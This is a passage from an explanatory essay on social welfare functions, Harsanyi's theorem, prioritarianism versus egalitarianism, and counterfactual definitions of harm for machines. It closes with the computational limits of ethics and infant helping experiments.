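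Sen proved that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another, on a private scale, is not enough to avoid Arrow's result. Blackorby and Bossert's version of the proof shows why. The rule has to compare options two at a time, so it can use only two figures for each person. Stretching and shifting a private scale can turn any two figures into any other two in the same order. The figures therefore give no information about the strength of a preference unless they can be compared with another person's scale. Comparing levels between people does avoid Arrow's result, even if nobody can measure the gaps.

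### Swaps, transfers and bystanders

Theorists test social welfare functions against general principles called axioms. Anonymity requires that swapping people's figures makes no difference, so (36, 1, 0) and (0, 36, 1) are equally good. All four rules satisfy anonymity, but so would the cost-cutting hospital, which gives everyone a weight of zero. The strong Pareto principle requires an option to rank higher if it is better for someone and worse for no one, which rules out the hospital. Maximin also violates strong Pareto, because it ranks (4, 4, 4) and plan B equally.

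The Pigou-Dalton principle concerns transfers of welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one that leave the giver at least as well off as the recipient and change nothing else. The strict version says that such a transfer makes the outcome better, while the weak version says only that it doesn't make the outcome worse. If Dora gives 3 of her 16 units under plan B to Emil, the figures become (13, 12, 4). The total is still 29 and the minimum is still 4, so the sum and maximin rank the two distributions equally and meet only the weak version. The sum of square roots rises from 9 to about 9.07, so it ranks the new distribution higher. Leximin does too, because the second-worst-off person now has 12 units instead of 9.

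The transfer here is of welfare, not money. Utilitarians usually favour moving money from rich to poor because that tends to raise total welfare, but Sen adds that the same reasoning can have cruel results. If a disability means someone gets less enjoyment from each pound, the utilitarian gives her fewer pounds than others, even though she is already worse off.

Separability requires judging a choice without regard to the welfare of people it doesn't affect. Suppose a plan would change Dora's and Emil's welfare from (16, 4) to (7, 7) and leave Farah's unchanged. If Farah's welfare is 10, maximin favors the change, because it raises the minimum from 4 to 7. If Farah's welfare is 0, maximin ranks the two outcomes equally, because she is the worst off in both. The other three rules rank the outcomes the same way whatever Farah's welfare. Separability is convenient because an agent that accepts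 it can plan for one ward without first learning how everyone else is doing. But an egalitarian who cares about the gap between Farah and the others has good reason to reject it.

Leximin passes all these tests but fails continuity, which requires that tiny changes in welfare not cause sudden reversals in ranking. Leximin ranks plan B above (4, 4, 4) but below (4.001, 4.001, 4.001). Moving from plan B to (4.001, 4.001, 4.001) would take almost 12 units from Dora and almost 5 from Emil, and Farah would gain only a thousandth of a unit.

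Blackorby and Bossert report that a few such axioms leave very little choice of rule. Suppose there are at least three people, and the agent can compare levels and gains but has no meaningful zero or fixed unit. If it accepts anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and continuity, it must be utilitarian. If it can compare only levels, and it replaces continuity with a mild condition against always favouring the better off, it must use leximin. These theorems support either rule less than they may appear to, because they depend mostly on an assumption about which figures are meaningful. For example, assuming that there is no meaningful zero excludes the square-root rule without any moral objection to it. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, likewise finds that rules based only on comparisons of levels and differences must ignore a range of distributional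 issues.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The last section mentioned that Harsanyi had an argument for adding up welfare that did not use a veil of ignorance. He published it in 1955, and *Measure of Morality* (2025) restates it in modern form. It concerns lotteries, which here means any options with uncertain results, and it has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory. One can then give every outcome a number, its utility for that person, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility, weighted by probability.
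2. The social ranking of lotteries obeys the same axioms.
3. The social ranking respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, for example, then it ranks them equally.

It follows that the social value of an outcome is a weighted sum of individual utilities, *a*₁*u*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ, plus a constant that does not affect the ranking. If the ranking is also impartial and the utilities are on a common scale, the weights are equal.

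Although these premises are about risk, they also limit how a prioritarian can value sharing. Suppose all three patients can have a utility of 7 for certain, or the hospital can toss a coin that gives everyone 16 or everyone 0. They all prefer the toss, which is worth 8 on average. A prioritarian who takes the square root of each possible result scores the toss at 2 per patient and the certain 7 at about 2.65, so she overrules all of them and breaks the third premise. She could instead work out each patient's average first and take the square root of that, which gives the toss about 2.83 and respects their wishes. But then her own ranking of lotteries no longer obeys expected utility theory, which breaks the second premise. Any curve breaks one of these two premises, so only a straight line satisfies both.

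Sen objected that utilities of this kind reflect how people choose between gambles and may not measure how well off they are. For example, cautious people might choose as if they were maximizing the average square root of their welfare. Their utilities would then be the square roots, and an agent who added them up as Harsanyi proposed would choose plan B, as the prioritarian did. The theorem shows that an impartial agent who accepts the premises must add up people's utilities, but it doesn't show that those utilities measure welfare.

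### A coin toss between two patients

The American economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two equally ill patients, Noor and Oscar. It could give the dose to Noor, or it could toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. An impartial judge thinks the two outcomes are equally good. Under expected utility theory, a toss between two equally good outcomes is as good as either one, so the toss is no better than giving Noor the dose. Diamond thought the toss was plainly better, because it gives Oscar a fair chance.

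Harsanyi answered in 1975 that people who act on behalf of others should meet higher standards of rationality than they do in their private affairs. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) recounts that Sen replied that he did not think a higher standard meant obeying this axiom. The same article adds that Harsanyi's premises prevent a society from being more cautious with people's lives than those people are themselves, which seems inconsistent with a higher standard.

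A better defence of Harsanyi is that Diamond has described the outcomes in too little detail. If it is unfair to deny Oscar a chance, then "Noor gets the dose after winning a toss" and "Noor gets the dose because the doctor picked her" are different outcomes, and the first is better. Preferring the toss is then consistent with expected utility theory. This saves the premise, but it requires the agent to count being denied a chance as one of the harms Oscar can suffer. And if defenders may redescribe outcomes whenever they like, no preference could violate the axiom.

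Diamond's case raises the question of whether to judge people's prospects or the outcomes they end up with. In a version with a third option, the hospital can instead order a shipment that has a one-in-two chance of arriving and contains a dose for each patient. On average, all three options cure one person. An agent that wants equal prospects ranks the toss and the shipment equally, above giving the dose to Noor, because each gives both patients a half chance. An agent that wants equal outcomes puts the shipment first and ranks the other two equally, since both are certain to leave one patient cured and the other ill. Many people would probably put the shipment first, the toss second and giving the dose to Noor last, a ranking that requires concern for both equal prospects and equal outcomes.

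*Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) defends judging an algorithm by people's prospects, arguing that this gives all interests equal consideration when nobody knows how the algorithm will turn out. It also describes the opposing argument of Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, who hold that what matters is whether people would still agree once the uncertainty had gone. Their argument is strongest when an agent already knows the pattern of results but not who will get which result. For example, a hospital that gives 1,000 people the same small risk of a disastrous side effect may know almost exactly how many will suffer it. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) raises a similar objection to Harsanyi's equal chances, which treat people equally in advance but allow any amount of inequality afterwards. It notes that Rawls's minimum protects the worst off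 but doesn't account for anything above that level.

### Levelling down

None of the four rules treats equality as good in itself. Suppose a disaster strikes the hospital under plan B and brings everyone down to Farah's level, so that (16, 9, 4) becomes (4, 4, 4). If inequality is bad in itself, the disaster has made things better in one way, although it has harmed two people and helped nobody. By the same reasoning, blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one way. In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) calls this the levelling-down objection.

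The American philosopher Larry Temkin accepts the conclusion. He thinks that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some people are. He also thinks it would still be wrong to blind anyone, because equality isn't all that matters. Parfit shows that such a mixed view need not be trivial. Its holders can say that everyone at 100 is worse than half at 100 and half at 200, since the second outcome harms no one. They can also say that everyone at 100 is better than half at 70 and half at 200, even though the second outcome has a much larger total.

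But the objection was that universal blindness would not be good even in one respect, not that egalitarians would recommend blinding people. Some egalitarians point out that deserved punishment or a kept promise can be good without benefiting anybody, so equality might be too. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) accepts that some things may be good in this way and denies only that levelling down is one of them. That seems fair, though it gives egalitarians who don't share his reaction no argument to answer. Parfit thought the objection strong but not decisive.

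Egalitarians can avoid the levelling-down objection by claiming that treating people unequally is sometimes unjust, rather than that inequality makes an outcome bad. Parfit tests this view with a world whose two halves have never heard of each other. Half its people are at 100 and half at 200, and the alternative is to have everyone at 145. Many people would prefer the alternative, but an egalitarian of this kind has no ground for preferring it, because nobody has treated anybody unjustly.

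Parfit himself suggested the Priority View, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He compared this to the way climbers near a summit struggle to breathe because of their altitude, and would struggle just as much if nobody were lower down. Similarly, a prioritarian thinks Farah's claim is urgent because her own level is low, and that it would be just as urgent if Dora and Emil did not exist. On this view, levelling down is a pure loss because only benefits to people count.

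The Priority View can explain a preference for the world in which everyone is at 145, but it does not guarantee one. The square-root rule narrowly favours the unequal world, by 12.07 to 12.04 per person. Reversing that result requires a function that gives more priority to the worse off, such as the logarithm. The view also does not account for complaints that are comparative. A child who gets one biscuit when her brother gets three may have such a complaint even if she is well fed.

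### One person who might be badly off

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, object to prioritarianism with a case in which only one person's interests are at stake. A healthy young woman learns that she will soon have one of two equally likely impairments, either a slight one that will make it hard to walk more than two kilometres or a very severe one. Before she knows which, she can take one of two treatments, each of which works on only one of the impairments. Suppose that, thinking only of her own interests, she is reasonably indifferent between the treatments. It seems that a stranger choosing for her could reasonably be indifferent too.

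Suppose instead that one person will have the slight impairment and another the severe one. Most people would say that the stranger should help the second. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think that this shift is right and that prioritarians cannot explain it. If a benefit matters more when it goes to someone at a low level, it should also matter more in the first case, where the woman might end up at one. A prioritarian would have to choose the treatment for the severe impairment in that case, even if the woman slightly preferred the other.

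In Parfit's example, Tom is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80. One act would raise him to 20 if he is at 10, and the other would raise him to 91 if he is at 80. The first gives him an average of 50 and the second an average of 50.5, so the second is better for Tom, but the square-root rule ranks the first higher, by about 6.7 to 6.4. In *Equality versus Priority*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that egalitarian views better respect both the unity of a single life, in which a person can trade one possible future against another, and the separateness of different lives, between which there is no such trade.

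Parfit replied by adding a second person, Ted. One of the two men is at 10 and the other at 80, but nobody knows which. Otsuka accepts that the stranger should now help whoever is at 10. But Tom has the same chances and possible gains as before, and the same ground for complaint if he turns out to be badly off and the stranger gambled on his being well off. Parfit asks why this complaint is good when Ted is there but not when Tom is alone.

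Parfit is right that the difference can't lie in anything about Tom, but egalitarians think it lies in the relation between Tom and Ted. When Ted is there, Tom may end up at 10 while Ted enjoys a benefit that Tom could have had. When Tom is alone, nobody else could have gained from the gamble he lost. So Parfit's reply may not persuade someone who already cares about how people stand in relation to each other.

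Thomas Porter offered a more modest defence in *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012). He argued that prioritarianism is a plausible response to the separateness of persons. It may disregard the unity of an individual life, but he did not think this counted straightforwardly against it as a theory of how to share things between people. Limiting the theory to such cases is reasonable, though a hospital using it would then need a different rule for patients whose treatment affects nobody else. O'Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed*, discusses one of Otsuka's own cases, in which prioritarianism can explain why one outcome seems better than another and egalitarianism apparently cannot.

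### Adding up small harms

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon imagined an accident at a television station. Equipment has crushed the hand of a technician called Jones and is giving him very painful electric shocks. The staff can free him only by cutting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left and millions of viewers. Scanlon thought the staff should free Jones at once, however many people are watching.

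For a utilitarian, whether Jones must wait depends on the number of viewers. Suppose that waiting would take Jones from 100 to 0, and that the interruption would take each viewer from 100 to 99.99. With more than 10,000 viewers, their total loss is greater than his, so utilitarianism requires Jones to wait. Giving priority to the worse off under the square-root rule raises the threshold only to about 20,000. A rule that gave them more priority would raise it further, but as long as Jones's loss has finite weight and each viewer's loss has some weight, enough viewers will outweigh him.

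Leximin would free Jones however large the audience, but for a reason that Scanlon would not accept. It gives priority to whoever is worst off, regardless of how much each person stands to lose. If someone else in the building were slightly worse off than Jones, leximin would leave Jones under the equipment to spare that person a mild headache. None of the four rules makes the one-against-one comparison that Scanlon's test requires.

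Taurek went further in refusing to add, since he would not count numbers even when each person would lose the same. He imagined a man who owns a drug that could save either him or five strangers, and who seems permitted to take it himself. Taurek inferred that the deaths of the five can't simply be worse, or the man would be obliged to prevent them. But a prerogative like Scheffler's explains the permission just as well.

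One can also argue that the number of people saved matters without adding up benefits. Let 1 stand for living and 0 for dying. By anonymity, saving only the first of three people, (1, 0, 0), is exactly as good as saving only the second, (0, 1, 0). By strong Pareto, saving the second and third, (0, 1, 1), is better than saving only the second. So saving the second and third is better than saving only the first. Leximin gives the same ranking, although it never calculates a total. Taurek could answer that saving the first person and saving the second are not exactly equal in value, only such that neither is better. A small improvement to one option need not then make it better than the other, just as someone torn between two careers may stay torn after one of them offers an extra £100. But saving another life is a much larger improvement than an extra £100.

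The argument does not settle Jones's case, because his loss is far greater than any viewer's. To protect him, an agent has to let large numbers count between similar harms but not between very different ones, and it is hard to find a stable place to draw that line. Suppose that one death is less bad than a thousand people losing both legs, that one person losing both legs is less bad than a thousand people losing one, and so on down through broken arms and sprains to headaches. After enough small steps, one death is less bad than an enormous number of headaches. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject one of the steps or deny that "less bad than" is transitive. Schönherr reports that Alastair Norcross accepts that enough headaches can outweigh a good human life, while Voorhoeve, Temkin and Dale Dorsey argue that they cannot. Schönherr criticises Dorsey's and Voorhoeve's attempts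 to block the conclusion.

The ordinary risks people accept give Norcross's side some support. If ten million people drive to a chemist for headache tablets, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of dying on the way, about ten will die to relieve ten million headaches. Hardly anyone thinks they should all have stayed at home. Someone who judges prospects can explain this and still hold that Jones should be rescued, because each driver accepts a small risk for her own benefit, while Jones gets nothing from the football. Someone who judges only outcomes will find it much harder to treat the two cases differently.

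### Whether distribution is a separate concern

An agent can care about welfare without caring how it is distributed, as a utilitarian does. An agent could instead value only equality, in which case it would think three patients at 0 exactly as good as three patients at 7, and would prefer either to plan B.

The prioritarian has a single concern, for each patient's welfare, and it gives more weight to benefits for patients who are worse off. Her view about distribution is part of that concern, so the two cannot be separated in this way. Some philosophers doubt that she differs from a utilitarian at all. They argue that if 4 more units for Farah would do more good than 4 more for Dora, then perhaps Farah's benefit is really bigger. If the square roots are the true measure of welfare, plan B has the largest total. Parfit thought this challenge could be met, but he chose to assume rather than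 argue that the size of a benefit differs from its moral importance.

The difference is real only if welfare can be measured in a way that doesn't already include the moral weighting. If Tom's own prudent choices between gambles provide such a measure, a prioritarian will sometimes refuse, on Tom's behalf, a risk that is good for him. Without such a measure, the same formula can express either view. The engineers who scored each patient by the square root of the years gained might have believed that later years do a patient less good, or that they do just as much good but matter less, and the system would choose the same plans either way.

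Relabelling of this kind does not work for the egalitarian, because the gap between Dora and Farah is not a fact about how either person's life goes, unless being worse off than someone else is itself a harm. Parfit denied that it is. He could not see how the existence of better-off people in America would have harmed people in Europe before anyone had crossed the Atlantic.

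## Definitions of harm and benefit that a machine could use

The rules in the last section rank outcomes by how well off each person ends up, regardless of who or what caused them. A hospital that wants to avoid harming its patients also has to know what its own actions changed.

By the most widely accepted definition, an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been, and benefits her if it leaves her better off. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account. The victim need not be badly off. Richens, Beard and Thompson point out in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) that someone who steals half of a lottery winner's prize harms the winner, even though half a jackpot is still a lot of money.

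### Pre-emption and omission

The comparative definition gives the wrong answer when a second cause would have done the same damage. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so by this definition the heart attack did him no harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The drone surely harmed the refugees, even though they would have died anyway.

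Omissions cause the opposite problem. If Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them, Robin is worse off than if Batman had given them to him, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Some omissions do cause harm, as when a nurse forgets a diabetic patient's insulin, so we can't solve the problem by excluding all omissions.

Both groups of researchers tried to repair the definition with causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, with an equation for each one that shows how it depends on the others. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, researchers change its value and recalculate the rest.

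### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues compare each act with a default action, which the person assessing harm must choose. In the golf case, the default is that Batman keeps his clubs, so keeping them harms nobody. If Robin had already paid a shop for the clubs, the default would be that the shop hands them over.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 saves 60% of those who would die and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures the disease in everyone but causes a fatal reaction in a random 20% of all patients. The results for 100 patients are:

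| | 50 who would live untreated | 50 who would die untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50 live | 30 live, 20 die |
| Treatment 2 | 40 live, 10 die | 40 live, 10 die |

Eighty patients survive under either treatment, so an agent that compares only survival rates cannot distinguish between them. But treatment 2 kills ten people who would otherwise have lived, while treatment 1 kills nobody. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

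The formal definition reproduces this difference. The harm to a patient is the welfare she would have had under the default action minus the welfare she actually has, or zero if the result is negative. Benefit is the reverse subtraction, also set to zero if negative. If living counts as 1 and dying as 0, and the default is no treatment, treatment 1 produces 30 units of benefit and no harm, while treatment 2 produces 40 units of benefit and 10 of harm. Each has a net gain of 30 units. Richens and colleagues proved that the expected gain from an act over the default always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. An agent that maximizes expected welfare will therefore accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit.

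Richens and colleagues make the agent more reluctant to cause harm by subtracting *λ* times the expected harm from each option's score. Any *λ* above zero makes it choose treatment 1. But suppose treatment 1 has run out. Treatment 2 scores 80 − 10*λ* and leaving everyone untreated scores 50, so with *λ* above 3 the agent would let fifty people die instead of twenty. Much larger values of *λ* can be reasonable when less is at stake. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole built from trial data, they found that a *λ* of 100 lowered the best daily dose only from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams. They calculated that a reduced dose could avoid 90% of the harm while losing 2% of the drug's average effect.

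Simply fining the agent for every death under treatment 2 works only while the facts stay the same. Suppose the manufacturers reformulate both drugs, so that treatment 1 now causes the fatal reactions and treatment 2 is the harmless one that saves 60%. The survival rates are the same as before, but the fine now steers the agent towards the drug that kills people. Richens and colleagues proved more generally that, for any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the act and the outcome, there is some change in how acts lead to outcomes after which an agent pursuing that objective does needless harm, even if it retrains. The proof assumes that there are a default and at least two other options, and that no option's worst result is as good as another's best. It doesn't show that such changes are common.

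The definition needs an extra rule for pre-emption. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, Richens and colleagues count only the direct effect of Alice's theft and ignore that it stopped Eve. But ignoring such effects is not always right. Suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to save him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The causal structure is the same as when Alice robs Bob of $1 and so stops Eve from robbing him of $2. Yet most people would say that the robbery harmed Bob and that the shot, all things considered, did not. Richens and colleagues count the direct effect of the robbery but the total effect of the shot, so anyone using the definition has to know which kind of case it is.

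### A default level instead of a default action

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default level of welfare. In their definition, an act harms someone if she ends up below the default level and the act, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. To test for causation, we may change the act while holding other facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack harmed him.

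The default level helps determine whether an omission counts as harm. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so going without them does not put him below his default. It might if he were Batman's caddy and had received a set every season for years. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but perhaps not in a European country where nobody expects one.

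In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) measure how much an act harms someone. They take the person's default utility or the utility she could have had, whichever is lower, and subtract the utility she ends up with. If the customary tip is $20 but a diner has only $5 and leaves $1, the diner harms the waiter by $4, not $19. Their definition also allows an act to neither harm nor benefit someone. If guests at a child's birthday party usually bring a present worth $15 to $20, giving a present in that range does neither.

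Their figures for the two treatments differ from those of Richens and colleagues because they set the default at being cured and compare every available option. They find that, out of every 100 patients, treatment 2 harms all 20 who have the fatal reaction, including those the disease would have killed. Treatment 1 harms 16, because 80% of the 20 who die under it would have survived under treatment 2. By the same method, leaving everyone untreated harms 46 of the 50 who die, because the other four would have died under either treatment.

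Beckers and colleagues object that if harm is measured against a default of no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues answer that when a drug works less well than another for some patient, doctors call it less beneficial, not harmful. Each side seems right about a different question. A patient reading the leaflet that came with her pills wants to know what they might do to her compared with not taking them. If a hospital withholds a better drug and a patient dies as a result, her family wants to compare what happened with what would have happened had she received it.

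The freedom to hold facts fixed also causes problems. Richens and colleagues imagine a soldier drowning in a river while two enemy snipers watch. The first will shoot the soldier if his officer tries to rescue him, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the second sniper fires. The officer could not have saved the soldier. But if we hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire and add a rescue, the soldier lives, so the officer counts as having harmed him. In another of their cases, a thief takes money from Bob and a kind colleague replaces it. Bob ends up where he expected to be, so the theft harmed him only if we raise his default above what he started with.

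The choice of default can settle a moral question before any harm is calculated. Beckers and colleagues consider a hospital that could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. Their default is that everyone stays in their current state of health, so they conclude that killing Billy harms him and leaving him alone harms no one. But in the treatment example, they set the default at being cured because good treatments exist. If the default for the five patients were also being cured, sparing Billy would harm all five. We can reject that default for them because they have no claim on Billy's organs, but that is a moral judgement and has to come from outside the definition. Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people will disagree about defaults, and regard this flexibility as an advantage.

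### What a clinical trial cannot show

Richens and colleagues can say that treatment 2 kills ten would-be survivors because they assume that the fatal reaction occurs at random. A real trial would show only that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients survive. No patient can be both treated and untreated, so the trial can't show how many of the twenty who died would otherwise have lived. Its results are compatible with any rate of harm from 0 to 20% for either treatment. Post-mortems could rule out harm from treatment 1 by showing that the disease caused every death. They could not determine the rate of harm for treatment 2, because some of the patients it killed would have died of the disease anyway.

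More recent work has the same gap. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends the penalty for harm to agents that make a series of decisions. In its example, an agent chooses between surgery and medication twice for each of four patients. Choosing surgery for everyone both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of those operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Switching everyone to medication the second time lowers the total to 29 and the rate of harm to a quarter.

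To estimate that rate from data, Li and colleagues need the correlation between patients' outcomes under surgery and their outcomes under medication, which no data can reveal. Suppose surgery is better by 1 point on average, and outcomes under each option follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. Their formula then implies that surgery harms about 24% of patients if the two outcomes are uncorrelated, and about 1% if the correlation is 0.9. They recommend trying a range of correlations, which is sensible but may leave a hospital with a very wide range of harm rates.

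Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object to counting harmed patients at all. They imagine three ways of managing latent tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent disease (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensive drug resistance (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
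| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop milder drug resistance (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A hospital that switched whenever a new option helped at least as many patients as it harmed could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics to weak ones, and leave most patients worse off than with no treatment.

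Sawant and Stensrud would call a treatment harmful only if it lowers average welfare. That prevents circular rankings, but it makes the two treatments in the earlier example equivalent again. A less drastic remedy is to compare every option with one fixed default, as Richens and colleagues do. Each option then has a single score, so the ranking can't be circular, although a different default may produce a different ranking.

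An agent also has to rely on its own model of the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to an AI's internal model, so an agent whose model is wrong could expect its actions to be harmless and still cause a great deal of harm.

### What makes a life go better

All these definitions assume a measure of welfare. Richens and colleagues use the preferences of the person affected. Beckers and colleagues usually do too, but they would let a parent's view replace a child's in judging whether refusing the child ice cream does harm.

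Philosophers, following Parfit, commonly divide theories of welfare into three kinds. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them.

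Suppose a dying composer is in severe pain. A sedative would end the pain but leave her too drowsy to finish her last quartet, which is what she most wants to do. A hedonist would probably call the sedative a benefit. According to a desire theory, it harms her. An objective-list theorist whose list includes both achievement and freedom from pain has to weigh one against the other. Even with a perfect causal model of the sedative's effects, the hospital would not know whether giving it to her helps her.

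Each theory has well-known difficulties. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. Parfit challenged desire theories by imagining that he meets a stranger on a train and hopes she recovers from her illness. If she recovers years later and he never hears of it, his desire is fulfilled, but his life seems no better. Objective lists can seem high-handed. Railton argued in 1986 that nothing could be good for a person if it would not appeal to him at all, even when he was fully rational and aware of it. He defended a refined desire theory, on which a person's good is what he would want his actual self to want if he had full information and made no errors in reasoning.

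A hospital can often avoid choosing between these theories because they agree on most of its cases. A broken hip is a harm under all of them, since it hurts, frustrates the patient's plans and keeps her from her friends. The choice matters most for sedation, dementia and the end of life, and for beings very unlike us.

### Whether a machine can be harmed

The formula for harm can be applied to any agent with a measurable goal. If we replace welfare with the cost-cutting hospital system's own objective, every rise in the price of bandages counts as harm to the system. This is close to Railton's claim that artificial systems have genuine interests, which McMahan disputed, arguing that they have no well-being.

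If hedonism is true, McMahan is right about any machine that feels nothing. He may be wrong if a desire theory is true, because well-being then consists in getting what one wants, and a machine with real desires would have well-being even without feelings. Railton's position would follow if pursuing an objective were enough for having a desire, but a thermostat pursues a temperature, and hardly anyone thinks that opening a window harms it. A defender of machine interests therefore needs a further condition, such as the ability to form plans and revise goals, and has to explain why missing an objective harms a machine that meets that condition.

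Having a reward function also doesn't settle what would count as success for the machine. Suppose an engineer tampers with the hospital system so that its reward counter always shows the maximum, whatever the hospital spends. The tampering gives the system all it could gain if its interest is in the reward, but does nothing for it if its interest is in low costs. If the system were a person, we could ask which of these mattered to them, or look at how their life went.

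Interests in Railton's sense are still useful. His merging car can bargain with other self-driving cars only if those cars have objectives, but they don't need to be any worse off when they fail to achieve them.

### The cost of working it out

An agent with a settled theory of welfare still has to find the best act, and there may be too many possible acts to check. Suppose a pharmacy stocks thirty drugs that interact unpredictably, and a planner wants the best combination for one patient. There are more than a billion combinations, and checking one a second would take 34 years. Each extra drug doubles the number of combinations, so a computer a million times faster could handle only about twenty more drugs in the same time. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, makes the same point with salad ingredients.

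Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as the square or the cube. The drug problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most researchers believe that no tractable method exists for such problems. Some other problems can't be solved by any program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. So no machine could always work out whether a program broke a rule against running software that never stops.

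Stenseke examined problems drawn from consequentialism, rule-based ethics and virtue ethics. The consequentialist problems include dealing with the number of possible plans, inferring causes and acting on partial information. A machine that follows rules has to reason logically from them, interpret their wording and anticipate other agents. A machine that acquires virtue from experience has to learn from limited examples. Stenseke found most of the problems in every category intractable and concluded that perfect moral machines are impossible.

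This conclusion concerns worst cases and perfect answers, so a machine could still usually be nearly right. It also applies to humans. It does not explain why an intelligent agent might lack concern for others, because finding the cheapest combination of drugs can be just as hard as finding the kindest one.

Deciding whether an act did harm can be intractable too. Beckers and colleagues' definition may require trying every possible set of facts to hold fixed. Ten facts give 1,024 sets, and forty give more than a trillion. Beckers and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, like the drug problem, but they expect real cases to involve few variables. Richens and colleagues reply that even their own simple drug model has a continuous range of doses and results, which no one could check one by one.

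*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) asks what an agent with limited resources should leave out. It represents everyone affected as a dot, with a line between any two who influence each other. An agent's breadth is the number of dots and lines it tracks, and its depth is the number of steps ahead it looks. A hospital with a hundred patients who could all infect one another has 100 dots and 4,950 lines to track. If it tracks five wards of twenty as single units, it has only five dots and ten lines. But it must then treat everyone on a ward alike, including a patient who is allergic to penicillin.

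Kanwal and colleagues define moral regret as the expected loss from such shortcuts, compared with the choices of an agent that had no limits. They argue, plausibly, that two people with the same values may disagree because one considers more people and the other looks further ahead. They also suggest that rival ethical theories are efficient strategies for different conditions rather than competing accounts of what is right. This is harder to accept, because a utilitarian and Ross might give the hospital's promised bed to different patients even if both had unlimited time to think.

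Their framework is also less neutral about values than they intend. It assumes that the true value of a situation is a sum of terms that each concern one individual or a pair. This rules out maximin, because the lowest of three people's welfare levels is not such a sum. The framework also gives each later step less weight than the one before, which makes the distant future easier to ignore. If the weight falls by a tenth every year, harm a century from now counts for less than a thirty-thousandth of the same harm today.

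## Experiments with children and adults

Humans are the only highly intelligent agents that psychologists can observe developing from birth. If Railton is right that concern for others develops along with general intelligence, children should show some of this concern early, before adults have had much chance to teach it.

### A dropped marker

Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, tested 24 infants aged 18 months, who could say few words or none. The study used ten tasks in which a man they had just met needed help. In one, he dropped a marker and couldn't reach it. In another, he bumped into the closed doors of a cabinet while carrying a pile of magazines. Each infant saw five tasks in this form and the other five in a control form, where the man did much the same thing without needing help, for instance by throwing the marker down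 on purpose. The control was needed because an infant who simply liked picking things up would do so in both versions.

In six of the ten tasks, infants did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man needed help, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. They took about five seconds on average to help, and 84% of the time they acted before he looked at them or said anything. They got no reward or praise.

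To do this, an infant has to work out what the man wants and be moved to help him get it. Her motive is less clear. A dropped marker does the man almost no harm, and perhaps infants just like joining in or seeing an action finished. In 2008, Warneken and Tomasello found that 20-month-olds who had received a toy for helping later helped less than those who had received nothing, so they probably had not helped at first in the hope of a reward. Robert Hepach and colleagues later measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with tension. The children relaxed about as much when another adult helped as when they gave the help themselves, so they did not seem to want the credit. But a child who only wanted to relieve her own tension would also relax in both cases.

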